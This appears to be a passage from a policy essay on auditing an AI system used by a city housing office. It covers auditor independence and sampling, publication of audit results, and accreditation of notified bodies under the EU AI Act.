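The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the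 effect was due to payment alone. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about housing officers. Still, a city could copy the design quite cheaply by having a national audit office assign the auditor and recheck a few results.

The auditor should also choose the sample. Suppose ten of the office's 20 officers catch 80 per cent of errors and the other ten catch 40 per cent, so the average is 60 per cent. If the manager picks eight officers from the first group for the test, the measured hit rate will be about 80 per cent, even if the auditor makes no mistake. The auditor should therefore get the full list of officers and draw the names herself. She should sample cases the same way, after comparing the number of cases in the log with the number of letters the office sent, because a random sample from an incomplete list can still be misleading.

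Audit results can help people outside the office only if someone is allowed to publish them. In the notified-body procedure, the notified body sends its decision and the reports of later audits to the provider, and authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. Outsiders can learn that a certificate exists without learning how the assessor tested the override. New York requires employers to publish summaries, and the Comptroller's staff needed these to discover how many problems the city's agency had missed. The AI Office will also have to publish its decisions when it finds a violation.

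Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep a full report confidential, since it might reveal trade secrets, personal data or the planted errors for the next test. The city can use its contracts to settle in advance what will be removed and to give the auditor the right to publish the methods, sample sizes and main results. Its contract with the software company also needs to give the auditor a test copy of the software and the logs. If the city waits until the audit to ask for them, the company can refuse or charge whatever it likes.

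### What accreditation adds

Accreditation means that a public or officially recognised body checks whether an auditing organisation is competent and impartial. For certifiers of AI management systems, the criteria include ISO/IEC 42006. *Article 28* of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority, which sets up the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring the assessors. *Article 37* requires the European Commission to investigate if there are doubts about the competence of a notified body (a designated assessor).

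Accreditation gives a city some protection against an auditor who has never examined an AI system. An incompetent assessor can also lose their designation, whereas an unaccredited consultant can keep working after a bad audit. But an accreditor checks the auditor's procedures and a sample of past work, so accreditation does not show that a particular audit of the housing office was good.

The designation also has to cover the task. The Council of the EU describes a list of codes for the products, biometric systems and AI technologies a notified body may assess. Biometrics is the only Annex III area currently on the list, so a notified body can't obtain a code for housing aid. None of the three categories of codes is specific to testing people. Notified bodies need expertise in all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but an engineer who can test a neural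 network may never have designed an experiment with officers. Before hiring an accredited auditor, the city should ask who would run the planted-error test and request a report of one that person has already run.
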